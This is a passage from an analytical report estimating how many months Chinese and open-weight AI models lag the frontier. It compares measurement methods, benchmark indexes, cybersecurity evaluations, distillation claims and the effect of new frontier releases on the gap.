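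scaling01 prefers this method because it doesn't depend on which two models happen to be nearest, and because it shows whether the gap is growing. But the answer depends on the kind of curve the analyst fits, and a line through older models is slow to register a real change of pace. scaling01 acknowledges that this could be unfair to K3. Against that, scaling01 counts only one or two changes in the frontier's trend in about five years. One came with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in the third quarter of 2024. The more doubtful one came with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Neither came from a larger model, so scaling01 doubts that K3's size alone would have caused another.

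An analyst can also compare the follower's actual score with a trend line for the frontier. Epoch AI's trend line reached K3's September score of 157.3 around February 10, which gives a lag of 5.1 months. This is a little longer than the interpolated 4.9 months because the actual frontier was slightly below its trend line in February.

### Kimi K3 on two indexes

scaling01 applied the methods to both the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index in July:

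| Method | Lag on the ECI, months | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index, months |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket | 4.4–5.3 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Interpolation | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Trend lines | 6.1 | 2.9 |

On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days before it, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days before it, which gives the bracket of 1.2 to 1.6 months. GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week before K3, also scored higher, but it doesn't affect the lag because Fable 5 had already passed K3's level a month earlier. The interpolated figure implies that K3 was about a third of the way from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.

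scaling01 fitted S-shaped trend lines on this index because scores cannot go above 100. The trend-line lag is longer than the others on both indexes. It measures the distance between typical Chinese and American progress, and K3 is only one of the models behind the Chinese line. The bracket and the interpolated figure are better for judging how far behind K3 was. The trend-line figure is better for judging how far behind China usually is, provided that K3 was an outlier and not the start of a faster trend.

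The choice of index affects the estimated lag more than the choice of method. Within either index, the highest and lowest estimates are about 1.7 months apart. The interpolated lags from the two indexes are 3.8 months apart, mainly because the indexes test and weight different abilities.

Converting one index into the other doesn't remove the disagreement. Before Epoch AI had any results for K3, scaling01 predicted an ECI of 158.3 for it, based on how the two indexes were related across other models. The 80 percent band ran from 154.5 to 162.0, a width equal to more than six months of progress at 14 points a year. K3's preliminary ECI was nearly 3 points below the prediction, and its September score was 1 point below it.

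### From error bands to months

At 14 points a year, one ECI point corresponds to about 26 days. The 90 percent band for K3's preliminary score ran from 153.9 to 158.2, a width of 4.3 points. That is about 3.7 months, four times the width of the bracket. Applying the band to the interpolated lag of 5.3 months gives a range of about 3.0 to 6.7 months.

The September data give a similar result without assuming a constant rate. Interpolating the lower end of K3's band in those data, 154.7, puts K3 7.3 months behind, and interpolating the upper end, 159.7, puts it 3.8 months behind. The bracket of 4.4 to 5.3 months reflects only the dates of two releases, so it is not a margin of error.

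Even these wider ranges leave out the uncertainty in the frontier models' scores. GPT-5.3 Codex has a band from 153.7 to 159.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro from 156.1 to 161.2, so we can't tell with much confidence which of the two K3 is closer to. But errors that all the models share don't change the differences between them. The right calculation compares the models within each simulated version of the data, as Epoch AI does for open-weight models.

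### Averaging the lag over a period

Measuring the lag on the day of a release gives a low figure, because the lag grows until the follower releases a better model. K3 was still the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's September 1 data, 47 days after its release. Its score had not changed, but the bracket for its lag had grown from 4.4–5.3 months to 5.9–6.8. Epoch AI calculates the typical lag by averaging the lag on every day in a period.

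For its US–China series, Epoch AI lists the models that set a national record when they came out. It drops the earliest on each side, LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, because probably neither was at the true frontier. For each day, it then measures how long it has been since the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model does on that day. Scores within 1 point count as equal.

This calculation produces the seven-month average for China. The longest gap, 14 months, comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model matched until May 2024. The shortest, four months, fits DeepSeek-R1 if the count starts at the release of o1-mini in September 2024. That suggests Epoch AI counts from the release of the American model that the follower has matched, which gives the longer end of the bracket. If so, using the shorter end would lower the average.

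Small changes in scores can have large effects under such a rule. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was 1.7 points below OpenAI's o3 in the data Epoch AI used, so it didn't count as level. In the September 2026 data, the two models are 0.95 points apart, just within the 1-point tolerance, so on those scores China caught up with o3 in November 2025.

Only Epoch AI's estimates of the models had changed. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, even the two models that fix the scale may be reconsidered. A lag calculation should therefore take every score from the same version of the data.

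Epoch AI has also published two averages for open-weight models:

| Comparison | Period | Average lag | Average score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | 2023 through 2025 | 7 months | Not given |
| Open-weight models behind the frontier | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months | 7 points |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | January 1 to May 28, 2026 | 4 months | 8 points |

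Epoch AI (2025) gives the earlier open-weight lag as three months in its summary and 3.5 in its notes, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The later figure comes from Edwards and Emberson (2026), *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. It is well inside that interval, so the two figures are weak evidence that the gap grew.

Epoch AI also calculated the two figures differently. For the 2025 figure, it measured how long open models took to reach each score level after the frontier did, then averaged over the levels. The 2026 figure is an average over days, so a long period without a better open model affects it more. The 2025 method also has to leave out levels that open models hadn't reached by October, some of which could have long lags.

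The 2025 figure covers nearly the same years as the seven-month average for China but is only half as long, partly because it includes American open models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until o1-mini came out in September 2024, so for a time the open-weight lag was zero. The matching rules also differ. The China series uses a fixed tolerance of 1 point, while in the open-weight calculation a model has caught up if the remaining difference is not statistically significant.

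### Why eight points went with four months

At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points should take nearly seven months to close. Edwards and Emberson found a gap of that size but an average lag of only four months. Most of the difference comes from their rule for deciding when an open model has caught up.

Epoch AI uses a method called bootstrapping. It draws a random sample from the full set of benchmark results, allowing repeats, and recalculates every model's score. Repeating this many times shows how much the scores depend on particular results. If an open model beats an earlier frontier model in at least 5 percent of these samples, it counts as having plausibly caught up with that model.

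Suppose an open model scores 148. Closed models set records of 147 on April 1, 150 on August 1 and 153 on November 1. On the following February 1, the score gap is 5 points. By the scores alone, closed models have been ahead since August 1, so the lag is six months.

Now suppose the open model beats the August model in 20 percent of the samples and the November model in 2 percent. Under the 5 percent rule, it has caught up with the August model. The frontier has been clearly ahead only since November 1, so the lag is three months. The score gap is still 5 points, because the tolerance affects only how dates are matched.

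Edwards and Emberson report that their average would rise from four months to six if an open model had to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with. The remaining difference between six months and nearly seven is small enough to come from rounding and the uneven pace of frontier releases.

Four months is therefore the average time since closed models became clearly better, while six months is the average based on the best estimates of the scores. The four-month figure is a cautious answer to whether a lead exists, but it probably underestimates the lead's size. It also gets shorter when the scores are noisier, because fewer of the old frontier models are then clearly better than the open one. A new open model could seem closer to the frontier just because it has few test results.

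The 8-point gap is an average, with a 90 percent interval from 7 to 11 points. At 14 points a year, that range is equivalent to six to about nine and a half months. A four-month lag would be a gap of roughly 4.7 points, which is below the interval, so measurement error in the average gap is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

### The same steps for France

These methods also apply to countries other than China. The French company Mistral AI released Mistral Medium 3 on May 7, 2025. It scores 135.3 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, higher than any earlier French model there. The next frontier model below it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130.0, and the next above it is o1-mini, at 136.6.

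- **Bracket:** Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 321 days before Mistral Medium 3, and o1-mini 237 days before. The lag is between 7.8 and 10.5 months.
- **Interpolation:** Mistral Medium 3 is 80 percent of the way from Claude's score to o1-mini's. This gives August 26, 2024, and a lag of 8.3 months.
- **Trend line:** Epoch AI's 14-point line starts on September 12, 2024, at 137.3, already above Mistral's score. Extending it backward gives about 9.5 months, but the frontier was rising more slowly before that date, so this is the least reliable of the three figures.

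Mistral Medium 3's bracket stays at 7.8 to 10.5 months across its whole 90 percent error band, which runs from 132.0 to 136.5. The frontier jumped from 130.0 to 136.6 in a single release, so every score in the band falls between the same two models. K3's band is about as wide, but it includes the scores of several frontier models released weeks apart, so a small error could change which ones K3 matches.

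Mistral Medium 3.5, released on April 28, 2026, scores 142.5, just below o1 from December 2024, which puts its lag between 16.3 and 19.5 months. France's lag roughly doubled in a year even though its best score rose by 7 points, because the frontier rose by about twice as much. For Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released eight days before Mistral Medium 3.5, the same calculation gives a lag of 5.0 to 6.4 months. These figures cover only models with enough test results for Epoch AI to score, so a stronger French model that few people had tested would make France's true lag shorter.

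## Why different tests give different lags

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, with test results that put it roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. A week later, CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had used several tests that DeepSeek's technical report left out, and V4 Pro did much worse on those. CAISI didn't accuse DeepSeek of misreporting anything.

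The table gives CAISI's results in percent, starting with the tests on which V4 Pro came closest to GPT-5.5.

| Test | Subject | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
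| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench | Software | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |

DeepSeek's claim holds up on mathematics and science, where V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five tests and came within a point on the fifth. It trailed by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 14 to 17 on the last three tests. Its combined score from CAISI was 199 points lower, which means that Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a task.

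CAISI weights its five domains equally, which also affects the lag it finds. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test it lists, so V4 Pro's score of 46 percent on that test may have counted as much as its three near-perfect mathematics results combined.

CAISI (2025) had found a similar pattern five months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking almost equaled GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge (89.3 percent against 89.8), and beat it on SMT 2025. But on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40 percent and GPT-5 scored 73.5.

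Developers' bias toward their own models does not alone explain the different lags, because independent evaluators disagree with each other by about as much as DeepSeek and CAISI do. On Artificial Analysis's index, yaroslavvb found V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap on record for an open model. Epoch AI's index, also independent, agrees with CAISI instead. On that index, GPT-5.5, which came out a day before V4 Pro, leads it by 9.4 ECI points, or eight months of progress at the usual rate.

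### Can CAISI's figure be trusted?

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, so its eight-month estimate is a government's assessment of its own companies' rivals. CAISI also wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so outsiders can't check it. Publishing the tasks would let anyone verify the results, but developers could then train on the tasks.

CAISI has answered part of this objection. It had fixed its test suite in advance, so it couldn't drop the tests on which V4 Pro did well. It ran the model on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty installation. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July, it reproduced two of Z.ai's own results for the model.

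Those checks show that the models worked properly on question-and-answer tests. They are weaker evidence for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, where the model works as an agent over many steps, inside software that CAISI chose. Even people who choose the tests in advance may have a good idea of which tests will suit which models.

Agreement from other testers is better evidence. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two models on four tests of agent work and found that GLM-5.2 had passed GPT-5.2. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues ran most of the tests themselves, and their suite doesn't include PortBench or any other CAISI test.

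CAISI's two assessments are harder to compare with each other. CAISI put V4 Pro's lag at eight months in May and GLM-5.2's at six in July, although the two models scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests that both took. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower than V4 Pro. The only large difference is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent and V4 Pro an estimated 32.

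The July assessment used a different suite of tests. It lists no test of abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest subjects, and adds a cybersecurity test called ExploitBench. Some of the two-month improvement probably comes from these changes. Small gains on nearly solved mathematics tests may also have helped GLM-5.2, because the logistic curve magnifies differences between scores near 100 percent.

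### Private tests and public ones

The analysis that timed threshold crossings on 17 benchmarks found a similar split. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on its eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on its nine public ones. From July 2024 onward, the gaps are about the same if only Chinese open models are included. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

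An obvious explanation is that developers train on the public tests. They can do this without cheating, because copies of the questions circulate online and end up in training data unless someone filters them out. Developers can also write practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark's, which Cloutier and colleagues consider easy when the benchmark is public. Either way, the model's score rises more than its general ability does.

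The 17 benchmarks can't prove this, because the private and public groups differ in other ways:

- **Subject.** All three of the benchmarks classed as reasoning tests are private. Open models could be weak at reasoning, or weak at tests they haven't seen, and the result would look the same.
- **Who ran the tests.** Four of the nine public benchmarks rely heavily on scores that developers or other outsiders submitted. A single independent evaluator ran every model on only three of them.
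- **Leaks.** Some of the private benchmarks are only partly private. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and testing a closed model on ARC-AGI means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Both leaks favor closed models, so they may make the private gap look too long.
- **Hosting.** Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. A badly configured host can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing.

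CAISI hosted V4 Pro itself and still found an eight-month lag, so a lag of that size can occur without bad hosting.

SWE-bench Verified and PortBench both test software engineering, but only PortBench is private. DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public test and by 16 on the private one, as one would expect if DeepSeek had trained toward SWE-bench. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. In July, CAISI compared this claim with GLM-5.2's PortBench score, which was 42 percent, well below that of the older Opus 4.6.

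GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap American model, also does well on SWE-bench and poorly on PortBench, and it scores within 7 points of V4 Pro on every test given to both. If this pattern shows that a developer trained toward public tests, then OpenAI did so too, and the practice doesn't set Chinese models apart. But weaker models may show this pattern simply because some tests are much harder than others.

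V4 Pro's result on CTF-Archive-Diamond supports that reading. A test has to be hard to show a large gap, but it doesn't have to be secret. The benchmark is public, and CAISI drew its 285 challenges from a platform run by Arizona State University, but V4 Pro was still 39 points behind GPT-5.5, its largest deficit on any of the nine tests.

Easy tests make the lag look smaller than it is. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2, V4 Pro, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview all scored between 95 and 100 percent on all three mathematics contests. GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview on SMT 2025 by 97.8 percent to 95.0, but the difference is within the margin of error. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, so one answer is worth more than 3 points. An analyst who measured the lag on these contests alone would find almost none and learn very little about how the models compare on harder mathematics.

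The lag looks too short when developers train their models toward the tests or when the tests are easy. New, difficult, private tasks reduce both problems. Performance on real work is the hardest to measure. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite, which would mean no lag behind that model, but they still preferred Fable for their own daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks, so their preference is only weak evidence about the models themselves.

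### How far behind in cybersecurity?

Cybersecurity has more lag estimates than any other skill, because governments want to know how long defenders have before attackers can download a model as capable as today's best. Even within cybersecurity, the lag depends on the task.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, at levels from technical novice to expert. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

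The second kind of test was a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a long operation by itself. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks a particular security skill or can't keep a long plan going.

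Together, AISI's results for GLM-5.2 give a lag of four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, as AISI had on its short tasks. This put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six months overall on CAISI's tests.

Kimi K3's results look much worse. It scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, where the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 reached the benchmark's highest level on none of the 41 tasks, while the American models reached it on an average of 20. K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models.

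The joint assessment doesn't convert these results into months, but earlier assessments allow a rough estimate. K3 beat GLM-5.2, which CAISI had placed level with Opus 4.6, released in February. K3 scored below the 40.7 percent that CAISI had recorded for GPT-5.5, released in April. That puts K3 between three and five months behind at its July launch. The estimate is uncertain because K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone. The two assessments also gave GLM-5.2 slightly different scores, 21 percent in one and 24 percent in the other.

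A deficit of 44 percentage points can correspond to such a short lag because the frontier had just moved very quickly. AISI describes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, as among the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023. A follower a few months behind had not yet made those jumps. AISI also warns that its four-to-seven-month range doesn't predict how soon open models will make similar jumps.

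In August, Z.ai published results for GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was behind both on ExploitBench. CyberGym alone would suggest that China had caught up.

Epoch AI reached a different conclusion by combining several tests into a cyber version of its index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model and performed about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the dates may explain some of the difference. AISI counts from one model's release to the other's. If Epoch AI counted back from October, its figure includes about two months when GLM-5.3 was already out.

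Open-weight models also trail in other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and reason about the assembly. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

### Distillation

Distillation could explain why a model does well on general tests and poorly on cyber ones. A model trained on a stronger model's answers can pick up the skills shown in those answers, but it can't learn from answers the stronger model refuses to give.

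Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. The Decoder suggests this would fit K3's results, because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive cyber work. A collection of Claude's answers would therefore contain plenty of programming and general knowledge but few examples of advanced offensive cyber work. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with such filters off, which revealed abilities that Moonshot could hardly have copied through the public service.

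In a joint November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made the broader claim that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

The test results don't settle whether this is true. Several of them fit poorly with the idea that blocked answers explain the gap:

- GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall. If Z.ai had relied on distilling filtered American models, one would expect the reverse.
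- Converted to months, K3's cyber lag of about three to five months is no longer than its overall lag on the ECI. K3 looks unusually weak in cybersecurity mainly next to its results on public tests.
- V4 Pro did badly on PortBench, which involves ordinary programming. American models answer such requests freely, so filters can't account for that result.
- Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3. Moonshot could have used its answers in the last stages of training, but most of the work on so large a model must have come earlier. Older Claude models could have contributed more.

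Distillation may still have raised Chinese models' general scores. A model that imitates good answers may do well on common tasks but fail on unfamiliar ones, which would also produce a larger gap on private tests. But training toward public tests would have the same effect, so scores alone can't distinguish the two. Evidence about distillation has to come from other sources, such as records of how Chinese developers used American services.

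### Budgets and settings

Evaluators can also make a follower look weaker than it is by running it badly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a short prompt, recommended by Z.ai, on how to lay out its answers. That drop is larger than the difference between GLM-5.2 and any of the American models on those tests. CAISI used the prompt, but an evaluator who hadn't read Z.ai's instructions could have reported a gap that didn't exist.

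Agent tests need a limit on how much a model may read and write. CAISI sets this limit in weighted tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Each token the model writes counts as 1. Each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every input token, new or reread, adds 0.02. A model that wrote 500,000 tokens, read 1 million new ones and took in 13.5 million input tokens in total would use 500,000 + 230,000 + 270,000 = 1 million weighted tokens, which is CAISI's limit for PortBench.

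Such a limit hurts models that need more text to reach an answer, but AISI's tests suggest that it isn't the main cause of the gap in cybersecurity. AISI originally allowed five attempts at each short task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of tasks, the open models still matched the same closed models as before. AISI thinks its results slightly understate the open models' abilities, though, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

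Models given the same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts to run. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a full run on its simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. The price of one Opus run would therefore pay for about 70 runs with V4 Pro. Extra attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same point, but they could help on tasks it sometimes solves. A lag measured at equal cost could therefore be shorter than any of the published ones.

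Testing American models with their filters switched off is the right way to measure how capable they are. It is less useful for comparing what an ordinary customer can do, because the public versions of those models refuse some requests that GLM-5.2 and K3 carry out.

### Estimates from October 2025 to December 2026

The most recent estimate, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

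Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since October 23. A China–US comparison would count from that day, which gives an initial lag of 52 days. The model did better on Artificial Analysis' main index, where it scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Opus 5.5 at 58.

Some estimates rest on judgment rather than a formula. In July, before most independent results were available, Lambert judged in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the gap had shrunk from a debated 6 to 9 months to perhaps 3 to 5.

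In the table, "nearest match" means that the analyst looked for an earlier frontier model with about the same ability.

| Date | Source | Follower | Tests | Method | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 (period covered) | Epoch AI | Chinese models | ECI | Average over days | 7 |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | ECI | Average over score levels | 3–3.5 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek's data, cited by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chosen by DeepSeek | Nearest match | 2 |
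| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 benchmarks | Nearest match | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | ECI | Average over days, with statistical tolerance | 4 |
| 2026 | Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Open-weight models | Nine public benchmarks | Threshold crossings | 4–6 |
| 2026 | Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Open-weight models | Eight private benchmarks | Threshold crossings | 8–10 |
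| Mid-2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | First closed model to score as high | 3.4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 15 benchmarks | Nearest match | 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | Nearest match | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | Nearest match | 4–7 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | ECI | Bracket | 4.4–5.3 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Bracket | 1.2–1.6 |
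| July 2026 | Interconnects | Kimi K3 | Various | Judgment | 3–5 |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 | Four agent benchmarks | Time to pass Opus 4.5 | 4.8 |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | Four agent benchmarks | Time to pass GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly | Comparison with closed models | 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of the ECI | Nearest match | 6–7 |
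| December 3, 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | First closed model to score as high | 3.1 |

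## How one new model can widen the gap again

Raschka's lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro grew by 29 days between November 4 and December 3, 2026, only because 29 days passed. Five days into that period, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which raised the ECI record from 169 to 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Five points is about four months of progress at the usual 14 points a year, but the release didn't add to the lag, because a new model above the follower's level can't change the date when the frontier passed that level.

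### What a release does to each measure

Suppose again that country A leads and country B follows. A reached 106 points on April 1 of year 1 and 120 points on October 1. B reached 106 on November 1 and will reach 120 on August 1 of year 2. On January 1 of year 2, A releases a third model, which scores 127. B will not match that score until December 1.

| Date | Score gap | Backward lag, days | Forward lag, days | Days until B matches A's best |
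|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, year 1 | 14 | 274 | 304 | 213 |
| January 1, year 2 (A's third model) | 21 | 275 | 334 | 334 |
| July 31, year 2 | 21 | 486 | 334 | 123 |
| August 1, year 2 (B's second model) | 7 | 304 | 334 | 122 |

The score gap grows by half overnight. The backward lag grows by one day, as it would have without the release. The forward lag rises from ten months to eleven because B now has to reach 127 instead of 120. B's remaining wait rises by four months, from seven to eleven, because three months of the old forward lag had already passed.

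A new record by A can also shorten the forward lag. If B gains *g* points a year, raising the record by *Δ* points postpones the catch-up date by *Δ*/*g* years. But the lag is then measured from the new record's release date instead of the previous one's, so it shortens if *Δ*/*g* is less than the time between the two releases. For example, GPT-5 Pro raised the ECI record by only 0.3 points in October 2025, two months after GPT-5. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 passed both in April 2026, so the forward lag was 243 days for GPT-5 and 182 for GPT-5 Pro.

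A lag calculated from trend lines grows immediately, because a high new score pulls up the frontier's line. The score also makes the line steeper, which partly offsets the increase when the analyst divides by the slope.

### Claude Fable 5.2

In Epoch AI's September data, the highest-scoring Chinese model was Kimi K3, at 157.3. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model in November was K3.1 Pro. The table shows how far each model was behind the frontier just before and just after Fable 5.2 came out.

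| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's score gap on the ECI | 11.7 points | 16.7 points |
| Kimi K3's backward lag on the ECI | 248 days | 249 days |
| K3.1 Pro's score gap on the Artificial Analysis index | 5–6 points | 11–12 points |
| K3.1 Pro's backward lag, by Raschka's method | 68 days | 69 days |

K3's score gap overstates China's distance from the frontier, because K3.1 Pro is a later version of K3 with more training. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra, which then held the ECI record, on the Artificial Analysis index. It also beat Fable 5.1 there, which has an ECI score of 166 according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on the ECI too, Fable 5.2 would have widened the Chinese score gap from 3 points to 8. That assumption probably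 flatters K3.1 Pro, since K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both did worse on the ECI than on the Artificial Analysis index. But Fable 5.2 added 5 points to the gap whatever K3.1 Pro's true score is.

Epoch AI also changed its statistical method around the time of the release. Bogaart and colleagues say the change moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. K3's score of 157.3 comes from the old method, so its gap to Fable 5.2 could be off by about a point.

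The Artificial Analysis figures need more care because the index changed between them. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. By December 4, after the switch to version 5, it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Linford (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops an AI index reshaped by hidden tests*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the new version with 59 points in late October. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 65. Fable 5.2 therefore accounts for about 6 points of the 8-to-9-point increase in the gap, and the other 2 or 3 come from the new tests and Gemini 4 Carbon.

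Dividing a score gap by the usual rate of progress is especially misleading just after a jump. At 14 points a year, K3's 16.7-point gap implies a lag of more than 14 months, but the frontier had passed K3's level only eight months earlier, with GPT-5.4 Pro in March. The record rose much faster than usual between June and November, from 162.5 to 174, or about 27 points a year.

Fable 5.2 probably lengthened the forward lag as well. At 14 points a year, a Chinese developer would need about 130 days to cover the extra 5 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) dates Fable 5.1 to September 1, and Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported at Astra's launch that Astra beat Fable 5.1. Astra's record was therefore at most 69 days old when Fable 5.2 broke it. If Chinese models keep gaining 14 points a year, the forward lag rose by at least two months, the difference between 130 and 69 days.

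It is still unclear whether Fable 5.2 was an outlier or part of a faster trend. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to records up to June, predicts about 168 for November 9, and the upper bound of its 90 percent prediction interval is about 174. The line would not reach 174 until April 2027. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI systems' own contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but they call Fable 5.2's score "just one data point."

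### How often the frontier has moved

GPT-4 held the ECI record for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No record since has lasted longer than 104 days. The table lists every new record from 2024 to August 2026 in Epoch AI's September data, along with the first Chinese model to match or beat each one.

| Frontier model | Released | Points added | First Chinese model at that level | Days taken |
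|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 29, 2024 | 0.3 | Qwen2.5-72B | 203 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 9, 2024 | 1.1 | Qwen2.5-72B | 163 |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 1.2 | Qwen2.5-72B | 129 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | 1.2 | DeepSeek-V3 | 189 |
| o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | 6.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1 | December 17, 2024 | 6.0 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 31, 2025 | 2.0 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 116 |
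| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 2.4 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 |
| o3-pro | June 10, 2025 | 0.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 2.5 | GLM-5.1 | 243 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 7, 2025 | 0.3 | GLM-5.1 | 182 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 2.8 | Qwen3.7-Max | 182 |
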